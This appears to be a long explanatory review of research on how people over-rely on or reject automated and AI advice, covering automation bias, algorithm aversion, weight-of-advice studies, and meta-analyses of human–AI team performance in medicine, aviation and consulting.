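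A second explanation is that people move their attention elsewhere. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that this connects automation bias with complacency, or monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. Someone with several tasks naturally gives less attention to the one the machine handles. Complacency can last for months without causing an error, because neglecting a gauge does no harm while the machine works. Automation bias shows up in a decision and can occur even when a person has only one task.

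The flight simulation gives this account mixed support. The students clearly stopped watching some of the gauges, but those with the aid were no better at following the target with the joystick, and they found the session just as difficult. If the aid freed some of their attention, it isn't clear what they used it for.

People may also follow a machine because they think it knows better. Students who believed more strongly that the aid made them accurate also made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.59 for commissions. On average, though, the students underrated the aid. They thought about 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when 94 per cent were. They still followed its wrong instructions, so people can rely on a machine too much without overrating it.

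Errors correlated most strongly with handing over responsibility. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These figures come from 39 people who answered a questionnaire after the flights, so some may simply have been describing what they had just done. But psychologists have found the same thing when people share a task with each other. In research that Skitka cites, people in groups of three thought of only 75 per cent as many uses for an object as they did alone.

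If responsibility spreads in this way, adding a second person may not help much. Skitka's next experiment compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors. However, each co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do, and so was often busy. On average, participants missed 1.9 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.3 of the six wrong instructions. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction made no clear difference either. Participants who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions (2.6, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training), but missed just as many unannounced events.

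### Not looking, or not believing

A person can make a commission error either by never looking at the gauge or by looking at it and believing the machine instead. Skitka tried to separate these causes by showing people both sources at once. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine plane. The computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges.

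Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no clear preference when both were equally reliable. Two more studies, about a car and a nuclear power station, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

Skitka concludes that people in the simulator made commission errors because they had not checked the gauges, not because they had seen and discounted them. That is plausible, but weighing two percentages on paper is much easier than reading a gauge while steering. In a busier setting, people can also look at a display that contradicts the machine and fail to take in what it shows.

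The car and power-station studies found a different bias. When one source recommended action and the other implied doing nothing, people tended to favour action, whichever source recommended it. In the power station, they leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (0.36) and towards the gauges when those indicated one (−0.38). In the flight simulator, the aid instructed people to press buttons, while the correct gauges often implied doing nothing. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore have been a preference for action.

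### Correcting an AI's figures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It cites an experiment in which people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. The effect looks less serious in the original paper.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 US crowd workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Half of the participants also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong.

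People who had to enter the right figure missed more of the AI's errors, as the safety report says, but they also rejected fewer of its correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66, though the two groups were about equally accurate after Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants. The extra work made people more reluctant to change the AI's figures, whether the AI was right or wrong.

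Whether leaving the AI's answers alone does more good than harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, a far higher error rate than most people would accept from a real tool. If the AI were usually right, the good would outweigh the harm.

People who disliked AI and automation were more accurate because they missed fewer errors. They also rejected more correct figures, but more than half of the figures were wrong, which favoured suspicious people. The result is a correlation among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier.

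Many of the missed errors probably had little to do with trust in machines. Participants caught 82 per cent of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. They spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). Someone who checks a figure carefully and still can't see what is wrong with it isn't showing automation bias in the original sense.

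Beck and colleagues also tested whether early errors would make people more careful. The first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the remaining seven. De Brito Duarte and Campos, by contrast, describe research in which people relied on an AI more later if their early impression was that it was accurate. In the emissions task, people had to notice the early errors themselves. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence, or because people were already trying as hard as they could.

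### Do experts do better?

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Crowd workers usually earn more by finishing quickly, and the result of the task doesn't affect them. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing work that fitted their jobs. The evidence was much weaker in the studies where experts doing their own kind of work did show the bias.

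Experts can also follow a machine that is wrong. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the program's rating was wrong than when it was right, and inexperienced ones did worse still. The experiment did not include readings made without the program, so this difference combines the harm of wrong ratings with the help of right ones. The advantage of experience may not carry over to other professions. In aviation, Mosier found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

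In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate, without help, the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images again with a real AI system's estimates, about half of which were highly accurate. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the level that a common form of DNA testing requires. If a sample has too few tumour cells, the test can miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment.

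In 38 of the 560 aided judgements, or about 7 per cent, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of the 25 per cent line moved to the wrong side with the AI. In another 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one. Overall, the experts became slightly worse at judging which side of the line was correct, although the AI made their estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

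Half of the judgements had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful changes out of 280 both with and without it. The average error in these cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points, compared with 19.4), which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias. But the errors varied widely, and with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

It is also uncertain how many of the 38 changes the AI caused. Experts' estimates of tumour cells by eye are notoriously inconsistent, and some experts would have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without help. A group that judged the images twice without the AI would have shown how many.

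### Anchoring on the machine's number

A person who anchors on a number may examine the evidence carefully and still end up too close to it. Researchers often measure the influence of a number by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20 per cent, the program gives 40, and she settles on 30. She has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the program's number, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the program, and 1 would mean she adopted its number. If the true figure is 20 per cent, Rosbach and colleagues would count her move across the 25 per cent line as an automation-bias error, though she may have split the difference without trusting the program blindly.

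Rosbach and colleagues estimated how much the final answers depended on each source. The experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The researchers treat any systematic shift towards the AI as anchoring, but a person who uses advice sensibly also shifts towards it. When two independent estimates are about equally good, a good rule is to average them, which gives each a weight of 0.5. People usually give advice from others a weight of only about 0.3, which is generally too little.

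The experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor, though less strongly, which is better evidence of anchoring. But the experts and the AI were estimating the same true percentage, so even without seeing the AI's estimate, an expert's second estimate would probably have been closer to it than the first in some cases. This may account for part of the 0.44.

Experts with more experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had felt more confident working alone, but those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when the AI was present, so a doctor's certainty may come partly from the program whose answer she is supposed to check.

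### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Language models can give reasons and sources with their answers, which should make checking easier. The August 2026 study of 46 physicians by Chanda and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. The physicians answered dermatology questions more accurately overall with help from an AI system. Before making their final choice, they rated whether each passage the system cited supported its answer.

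| Physician's view of the citations | Switched when the system was right and they were wrong (RAIR) | Kept their answer when they were right and the system was wrong (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the system's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, but almost never did so when no citation seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues think that physicians often failed to notice that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct.

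The percentages are imprecise because they come from only 23 and 25 cases. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 53 per cent, and the second from 79 to 100. The researchers also did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians judged whether a citation was supportive after seeing the system's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage more generously. Questions on which a wrong answer is easy to support may also be harder in other ways. To test whether citations cause physicians to give in, researchers would have to randomly attach good, irrelevant and contradictory passages to right and wrong answers.

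The study had no group without citations, so it can't show whether citations did more good than harm. Wrong advice can do damage even without them. Chanda and colleagues cite another study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered clinicians' accuracy, although the clinicians had training in AI literacy.

Omission errors are harder to study in this way because they happen when a machine gives no warning. A system that withholds predictions when its confidence is low gives wrong advice less often. In an experiment with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some predictions reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which a condition that is present goes undetected.

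### How common is it?

Published rates of automation bias vary partly because researchers calculate them from different totals. The 7 per cent in the pathology study is a share of all aided judgements, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found similar rates of 6 to 11 per cent. In the dermatology study, physicians changed 17 of 736 decisions, or 2 per cent, from right to wrong when the system disagreed. But those 17 were 35 per cent of the 48 decisions in which the physician was initially right and the system was wrong.

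The first way of counting measures how much damage to expect in a day's work, and that figure falls as the machine improves. The second measures how well people protect themselves when the machine is wrong. If a hospital bought a better program, the first figure could fall even as its doctors became less likely to catch the remaining errors.

People also change right answers for reasons other than bad advice. Physicians in the dermatology study abandoned 23 right answers in total, so six must have matched the system's advice. In those cases, the physicians may have had second thoughts or clicked the wrong option.

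People sometimes reject a machine's correct advice more often than they follow its wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on a task in which an AI sometimes contradicted their first answer. People switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of cases in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. The study tested only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, so it may understate how often automation misleads people.

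### Is it a bias or sensible trust?

People who follow a good machine will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, and this alone doesn't make them biased. In the dermatology data, for example, when only one of the physician and the system was right at first, it was usually the system. The system was right in 121 of 144 such decisions (84 per cent) when a citation seemed supportive, and still in 50 of 75 (67 per cent) when none did.

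A physician who knew only the averages would have done best to accept the system's answer every time, which would have given 171 right answers in these 219 cases. The physicians got 141. By the usual definition they over-relied on the system 17 times, but they missed far more right answers by rejecting its advice. Chanda and colleagues do not describe the physicians' behaviour as indiscriminate deference, and the counts support them. However, the physicians could also read the passages, so they had more information than the averages. It is worrying that the passages persuaded them in 15 cases where the system's answer was wrong.

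Whether a person should have checked depends on how long checking takes, how many errors it catches, and how serious those errors are. Suppose a program is wrong in 2 of 100 cases, a check takes three minutes, and a check catches half of the errors. Checking all 100 cases takes five hours and prevents one error. That is well worth the time if the program looks for tumours, but not if it suggests tags for holiday photographs. Checking for longer also does little good if people don't know the rules, as with the hard errors in the emissions task.

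By this standard, the flight simulation is still some of the best evidence of a real bias. Students without the aid noticed almost every event that it failed to announce, so the task was not too hard. Students with the aid could check it by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate, and they had good reason to look, since by their own estimates its instructions were wrong almost one time in five. The students' main defence is that little depended on the result. Participants in the mammography, pathology and dermatology studies knew their field, but the evidence they saw was harder to interpret and they had no infallible gauge to consult. None of these studies can fully separate the machine's influence from other reasons for giving a different answer.

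It is less certain that people are biased towards machines in particular. In Skitka's imagined emergencies, participants trusted a computer no more than a gauge of the same reliability. When Tossell and colleagues gave military cadets either a robot or a human adviser in an imagined war, about half of each group changed their answer after the first piece of advice. To show that people defer more to machines, researchers would have to give them the same wrong advice, with the same record of accuracy and requiring the same effort to check, and vary only whether it came from a machine or a person.

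## When do people overrule a machine that is right?

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared people's forecasts with those of simple formulas, on questions such as who would do well academically or break parole. The formulas did better, but the experts they outperformed were sceptical. A later analysis of 136 studies on health and behaviour found that formulas outperformed people by 10 per cent on average. Many firms and professionals still forecast without them.

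This reluctance is an example of algorithm aversion. In this research, an "algorithm" can be any fixed rule for making forecasts, and the best-known experiments used statistical models much simpler than today's AI.

### Losing confidence after a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer. They used details from past business students' applications to predict how well each student had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model used the same details to make its own predictions.

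One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off each one was. A second group watched the model's forecasts and results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was more accurate than the participants but still made large errors. Its forecasts missed by 23 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for theirs. People who had seen it make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same happened when the alternative was another person's forecasts, and when the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were about twice as large as the model's.

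Across five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both the model's results and the human results saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference could be due to chance. In one airline experiment, for example, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right, 63 per cent bet on it if they had not seen it err, and 55 per cent if they had.

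Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In the airline task, participants with no practice expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed only six. Those who had watched it expected about 15, still too many but much closer. People who had seen both sets of forecasts still thought, on average, that the model was the better forecaster. They estimated that it would be off by 6.5 ranks and they themselves by 8.3. Yet across the experiments, most people who had seen the model perform made the mistake of betting on the human.

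### Why a machine's mistakes count for more

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues suggested in 2002 that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so its mistakes stand out. In line with this, the airline participants expected 30 exact answers from the model and only 17 from themselves, which left more room for the model to disappoint them. But those who had watched the model said afterwards that it had done about as well as they expected. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because they may have forgotten how much they had expected.

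Practice also lowered the number of answers people expected to get exactly right, from about 17 to eight. So they had noticed their mistakes, but their general confidence in their forecasts hardly changed.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that every group in the airline task thought the model was more likely than a person to be exactly right. This contradicts another version of the idea, in which people hold out for a perfect answer and believe that only a human can give one.

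This result also fits poorly with an explanation that Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed in 2020. They argued that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one feels larger than the same difference between two bad forecasts. Suppose a person is exactly right half the time and off by 20 the other half, while a model is always off by 8. The model's average error is 8 and the person's is 10. But if an error feels only as bad as its square root, the average becomes 2.8 for the model and 2.2 for the person, so the person seems better. Diminishing sensitivity could therefore lead people to gamble on human judgement when outcomes are hard to predict, but only if they think the human has the better chance of a near-perfect answer, and the airline participants thought the model had the better chance.

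People may also overrule a machine because they believe it can't learn or recognise an unusual case. A fixed formula will repeat a mistake that a person might learn to avoid. Participants in both tasks thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They thought humans were better at spotting exceptions among business students, but not among states. Since people turned away from the model in both tasks, the belief about learning is the more promising explanation. That belief was wrong here, at least over a short practice. In an experiment where everyone made 15 forecasts with feedback, people's average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles during practice to 28.6 afterwards.

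Overconfidence probably contributes as well. When the researchers made the target easier by paying for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, participants became more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and they chose the model less often.

### A small say in the result

If people object to being stuck with a machine's mistakes, letting them correct its output should make them more willing to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) tested this with forecasts of school students' mathematics scores. Participants were told that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose to use it, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

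In a larger online experiment, 47 per cent of people chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. That rose to 71 per cent when they could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 or 10 percentiles, and 68 per cent when the limit was 2. Adjusting by two percentiles makes little difference when a model misses by 17.5, so people seem to value having some control more than the corrections they can make. Those allowed to adjust by 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by only five on average.

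More people used the model, so their forecasts improved, but too much freedom to overrule it can cancel this benefit. In the airline task, 77 per cent chose the model when they could change up to ten of its 20 forecasts by any amount, yet that group was no more accurate than the group that couldn't change any.

Nobody in these three experiments had seen the model make a mistake before choosing, so hearing that an algorithm is imperfect may be enough to discourage people from using it. In a fourth experiment, people used the model first, and those who had been able to adjust it were more tolerant of its errors and more willing to keep using it.

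### When people prefer the algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in people who had seen no results. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that he weighed 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the advice was the average guess of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses.

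On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was labeled as the algorithm's, and 30% when it was labeled as other people's. This share is called the weight of advice. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice, but only to 149 on other people's. The man weighed 164 pounds, so labeling the advice as the algorithm's made people more accurate.

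The same preference appeared when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 compared with 0.21) and how attractive or funny one stranger would find another (0.38 compared with 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics who study judgement to predict the result about attraction. The academics wrongly expected people to give the algorithm less weight than other people's opinions.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, some participants were told that their advice came from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates, and others were told that it came from one person. The best weight for one person's advice is about 0.5, but advice based on 314 estimates should replace a participant's own guess almost completely, so its best weight is close to 1. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of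 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, which left the algorithm's much further below its best weight.

People are also less keen on an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment. In the airline task, 88 per cent preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66 per cent preferred it to their own. Apparent distrust of machines may therefore come partly from people's general tendency to overrate their own opinions.

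Seventy US national security professionals gave all advice less weight than members of the public did, and showed none of the public's clear preference for the algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that this made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. The members of the public did forecast better with the algorithm's advice, but the comparison rests on three events, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12 per cent chance to something that happened.

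### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

Experts may also adjust their judgements towards a machine's answer without becoming more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with an AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists.

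The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though the radiologists moved their estimates towards them. The predictions helped when they were highly certain or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when they were uncertain or the radiologist was already confident. Extra information can't make a perfect Bayesian reasoner worse on average, so the radiologists must have combined the predictions badly with their own information.

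To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues had some of them assess the same patients with and without the AI, and compared their estimates with what Bayes' rule required. They describe a person's final estimate with this formula:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from one's own information)

In a correct calculation, b and d are both 1. If b is larger than d, the person gives the AI too much weight relative to their own information, which the researchers call automation bias. If b is smaller than d, the person gives the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists showed automation neglect.

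In the example of the radiologist and the flagged mammogram, the flag should multiply her odds of 3 to 7 by four, giving 12 to 7. This would raise her estimate from 30 to 63 per cent. If b is one half, she multiplies her odds only by the square root of four, which is two. That gives 6 to 7, or 46 per cent.

Someone who made only this mistake would still benefit from the AI, though less than they could. The harm comes from treating the AI's prediction as independent of what they have already seen, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. Suppose the flag is mostly a response to the same shadow that worried the radiologist. Among images that look like this to her, the flag might be only one and a half times as common when there is cancer as when there is not. Her odds should rise to 4.5 to 7, or 39 per cent. If she counts the flag as independent evidence at half weight,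 she again ends up at 46 per cent, which is now too high, even though she gives the program too little weight in general.

Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct some errors and make others worse. Open distrust doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since only 16 per cent said the AI was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly, or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI works. The AI was an older system that used only the X-ray, so a newer one that also used the clinical history might overlap even more with what a radiologist knows.

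### Which conditions favour which error

Experiments on aversion, appreciation and automation bias make different comparisons, so one person can show all three. In a typical aversion experiment, people choose between a human's forecasts and an algorithm's. Appreciation experiments compare how much weight people give the same advice when it is labelled as coming from a person or from an algorithm. Automation-bias experiments test whether people catch a machine's mistakes.

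People are more likely to turn against a machine when they see its errors. Participants who watched the business-school model saw it repeatedly miss by a wide margin, whereas Logg's participants saw no results. Logg and colleagues point out that most people in the 2015 experiments who hadn't seen any forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent. In the flight simulation, the aid was rarely wrong, and a student who didn't look at the gauges could easily miss its mistakes.

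The effort of checking also matters. Following the flight aid saved people a look at the gauges, but choosing the model in the forecasting experiments saved them no work, because everyone had to enter their own forecasts whichever set counted for pay. In the emissions task, people changed fewer of the AI's figures when they had to supply the right ones, which also suggests that people are more likely to leave a machine's output alone when changing it takes effort.

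It also matters whether people form their own answer before they see the machine's. People may refuse to hand a decision to a machine but still stay close to its forecast when they can see it. In the mathematics-score experiment, 68 per cent of participants who had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own chose their own. Another group saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as they liked. Their forecasts were only 8 percentiles away from the model's on average, compared with 19 for people who made theirs without seeing it.

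Expertise seems to protect people from following bad advice, but it also seems to make them more likely to ignore good advice, as with the security professionals. The mammography experiment showed that this protection isn't reliable.

The effect of subjective tasks is less clear. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* describes an experiment in which 744 US adults read about advances in AI and 747 read about other advances in the same fields. People trusted the AI advances less, especially in dating and relationships, and the gap was smallest in medicine. Yet when Logg's participants predicted attraction, they gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's. They were estimating someone else's taste, which has a right answer, rather than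 letting a machine choose their own partner. Stated trust in a news story may also be a poor guide to how people use a particular piece of advice.

### Aversion to language models

People still reject good advice from large language models. In the 2026 dermatology study, physicians rejected more than a third of the system's corrections. This under-reliance may not be aversion to machines, because people also give too little weight to advice from other people. The study had no human adviser for comparison.

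In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people hardly overreacted to the errors they saw. The prize was 50 cents, so if the error rate they had seen continued, the tool was worth 45 cents per attempt after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. Average bids fell only from 27 to 21 cents, which means people undervalued the tool far more after one error than after five. Part of the gap may reflect doubts about their own prompts, and again there was no comparison with a human who made the same errors.

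Low use at work is even harder to interpret. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a survey in which 54 per cent of workers had bypassed their AI tools and done a task by hand in the previous month. Some of them may have been right to do so. It also cites a 2025 field experiment by METR, in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools while believing the tools had saved them time.

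In Qi and Wang's mathematical model, workers who underrate an AI spend too much effort on each project. They complete fewer projects than they could, but their output still rises as the AI improves. Workers who overrate it may cut their effort so far that a better AI lowers their output. Underrating the AI is the safer error in this model, though a patient can still be harmed when a doctor rejects an AI's correct diagnosis.

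## Do people and machines decide better together, and can people tell?

A person and a machine that make different mistakes could do better together than either would alone. Researchers call this complementarity, or synergy. To test for it, they have to measure the person alone, the machine alone and the pair, because the pair must beat whichever does better alone. The physicians who answered dermatology questions with a language model became more accurate but remained less accurate than the model alone, and the radiologists who saw an AI's predictions did not improve on average.

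### What 106 experiments add up to

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined whether people and AI perform better together than either does alone. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and found 74 papers with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

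The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted the results to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% range |
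|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when deciding between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when people were stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

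AI clearly helped people, although the 0.64 figure may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing this benefit were more likely to be published. But people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, so by the measures in these experiments, it would have been better to leave each task to the better one.

A hospital or firm can only do that if it knows in advance which one is better. It may also care about more than average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including to catch rare mistakes that do great damage. If the law requires a human decision, the useful comparison is between people working with AI and people working alone.

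### Why it matters who is stronger

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

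Some of this difference would appear even if people judged the advice equally well on both tasks. Suppose they switch to the AI's answer in 60 per cent of the cases where only the AI is right, and keep their own in 70 per cent of the cases where only they are right. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will score 70 per cent on the hotel reviews, below the AI alone, and 83 per cent on the birds, above both the AI and people working alone. When the AI is stronger, its advice has to raise the person's score by more than the gap between them before the pair does better than the AI alone. But the real score on the birds was higher than 83 per cent, so people may have judged the advice better there.

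The contrast between deciding and creating is harder to interpret. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts of a text or picture. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, so some of the effort was wasted. But only 34 comparisons involved creating something, and their average gain could be due to chance. The statistical evidence that the two kinds of task differ is stronger than the evidence that working together improves creative work.

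### The same test with generative AI

Most systems in the 2024 analysis were classifiers, which sort cases into categories. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the results may not apply to work with current systems.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore ran a new analysis of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. The analysis covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with generative AI did better than people alone (0.53), but again worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35, with a range from −0.52 to −0.18).

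The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't test the AI alone. Leaving out the eight experiments with the most unusual results shrinks the loss to −0.20. The agents may also have missed or misread studies. A second AI system from a different model family checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors, but the researchers call for larger independent checks. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it lags behind the newest models.

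Pairs did better, compared with both people alone and the better of the two partners, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had planned this division in advance. The new analysis also found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but the earlier one found no such effect. The researchers treat these findings as hypotheses to test, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

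In the new analysis, people alone and AI alone performed about equally well on creative tasks, but AI alone did much better on decisions. This makes it more likely that the earlier contrast between deciding and creating was partly due to how well AI performed relative to people on each kind of task.

### The consultants and GPT-4

The best-known experiment on professional work with a language model took place in 2023, when such models were new to most firms. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and the rest had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts.

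GPT-4 was well suited to one set of tasks, which involved developing a product and bringing it to market. Consultants who used it on these tasks completed 12.2 per cent more of them, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work of 40 per cent higher quality, according to the summary in Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026).

The researchers also wanted a task that people could do and GPT-4 could not, which was hard to find. One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, written by one of the researchers, explains that they had to exploit the model's blind spots to get an answer that was wrong but convincing. They chose a business case in which consultants had to combine information from a spreadsheet and interviews. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of consultants solved it, compared with 60.0 and 70.6 per cent in the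 two groups with GPT-4.

The 40 per cent gain does not show complementarity, because the experiment had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone. GPT-4's unedited answers might have been as good as the consultants' edited ones, or better. The business case was designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 on it did much better than the AI but worse than colleagues who worked without it. Most of those who used it still reached the right answer, so they did not simply copy its output.

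The business case shows how much harm a convincing wrong answer can do, but not how often consultants get one, because the researchers looked for a case that would produce one. MIT Sloan reports that even highly skilled workers could not easily tell which tasks were beyond the model's abilities.

Harvard D3 (2026) notes that the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026, by which time GPT-4 was an old model. The study is therefore weak evidence of what current systems can do. But the general problem has persisted, and Bengio and colleagues still described performance as "jagged" in 2026, as we would expect from Gans's model.

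### Less accurate and more confident

People could avoid much of this harm if they felt less sure of an answer when the AI was wrong. But Qi and Wang cite a study in which unreliable advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer, and some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that the model would make up its answers, and it was almost always wrong.

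In the second experiment, some participants also earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. This experiment was the only one that measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Right answers | Declined to answer | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 28% | 17% | 30 |
| AI, no money | 10% | 1% | 76 |
| No AI, money | 33% | 21% | 38 |
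| AI, money | 17% | 2% | 74 |

The claim about accuracy and confidence combines results from different conditions. Without money at stake, accuracy fell to about a third and confidence rose to two and a half times its level without AI. With money at stake, accuracy only halved and confidence roughly doubled.

Participants without AI or money were on average about as confident as they were accurate. With AI, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 66 points. Participants did not rate their confidence as a probability, so this gap is only a rough measure of calibration, but it is too large to dismiss.

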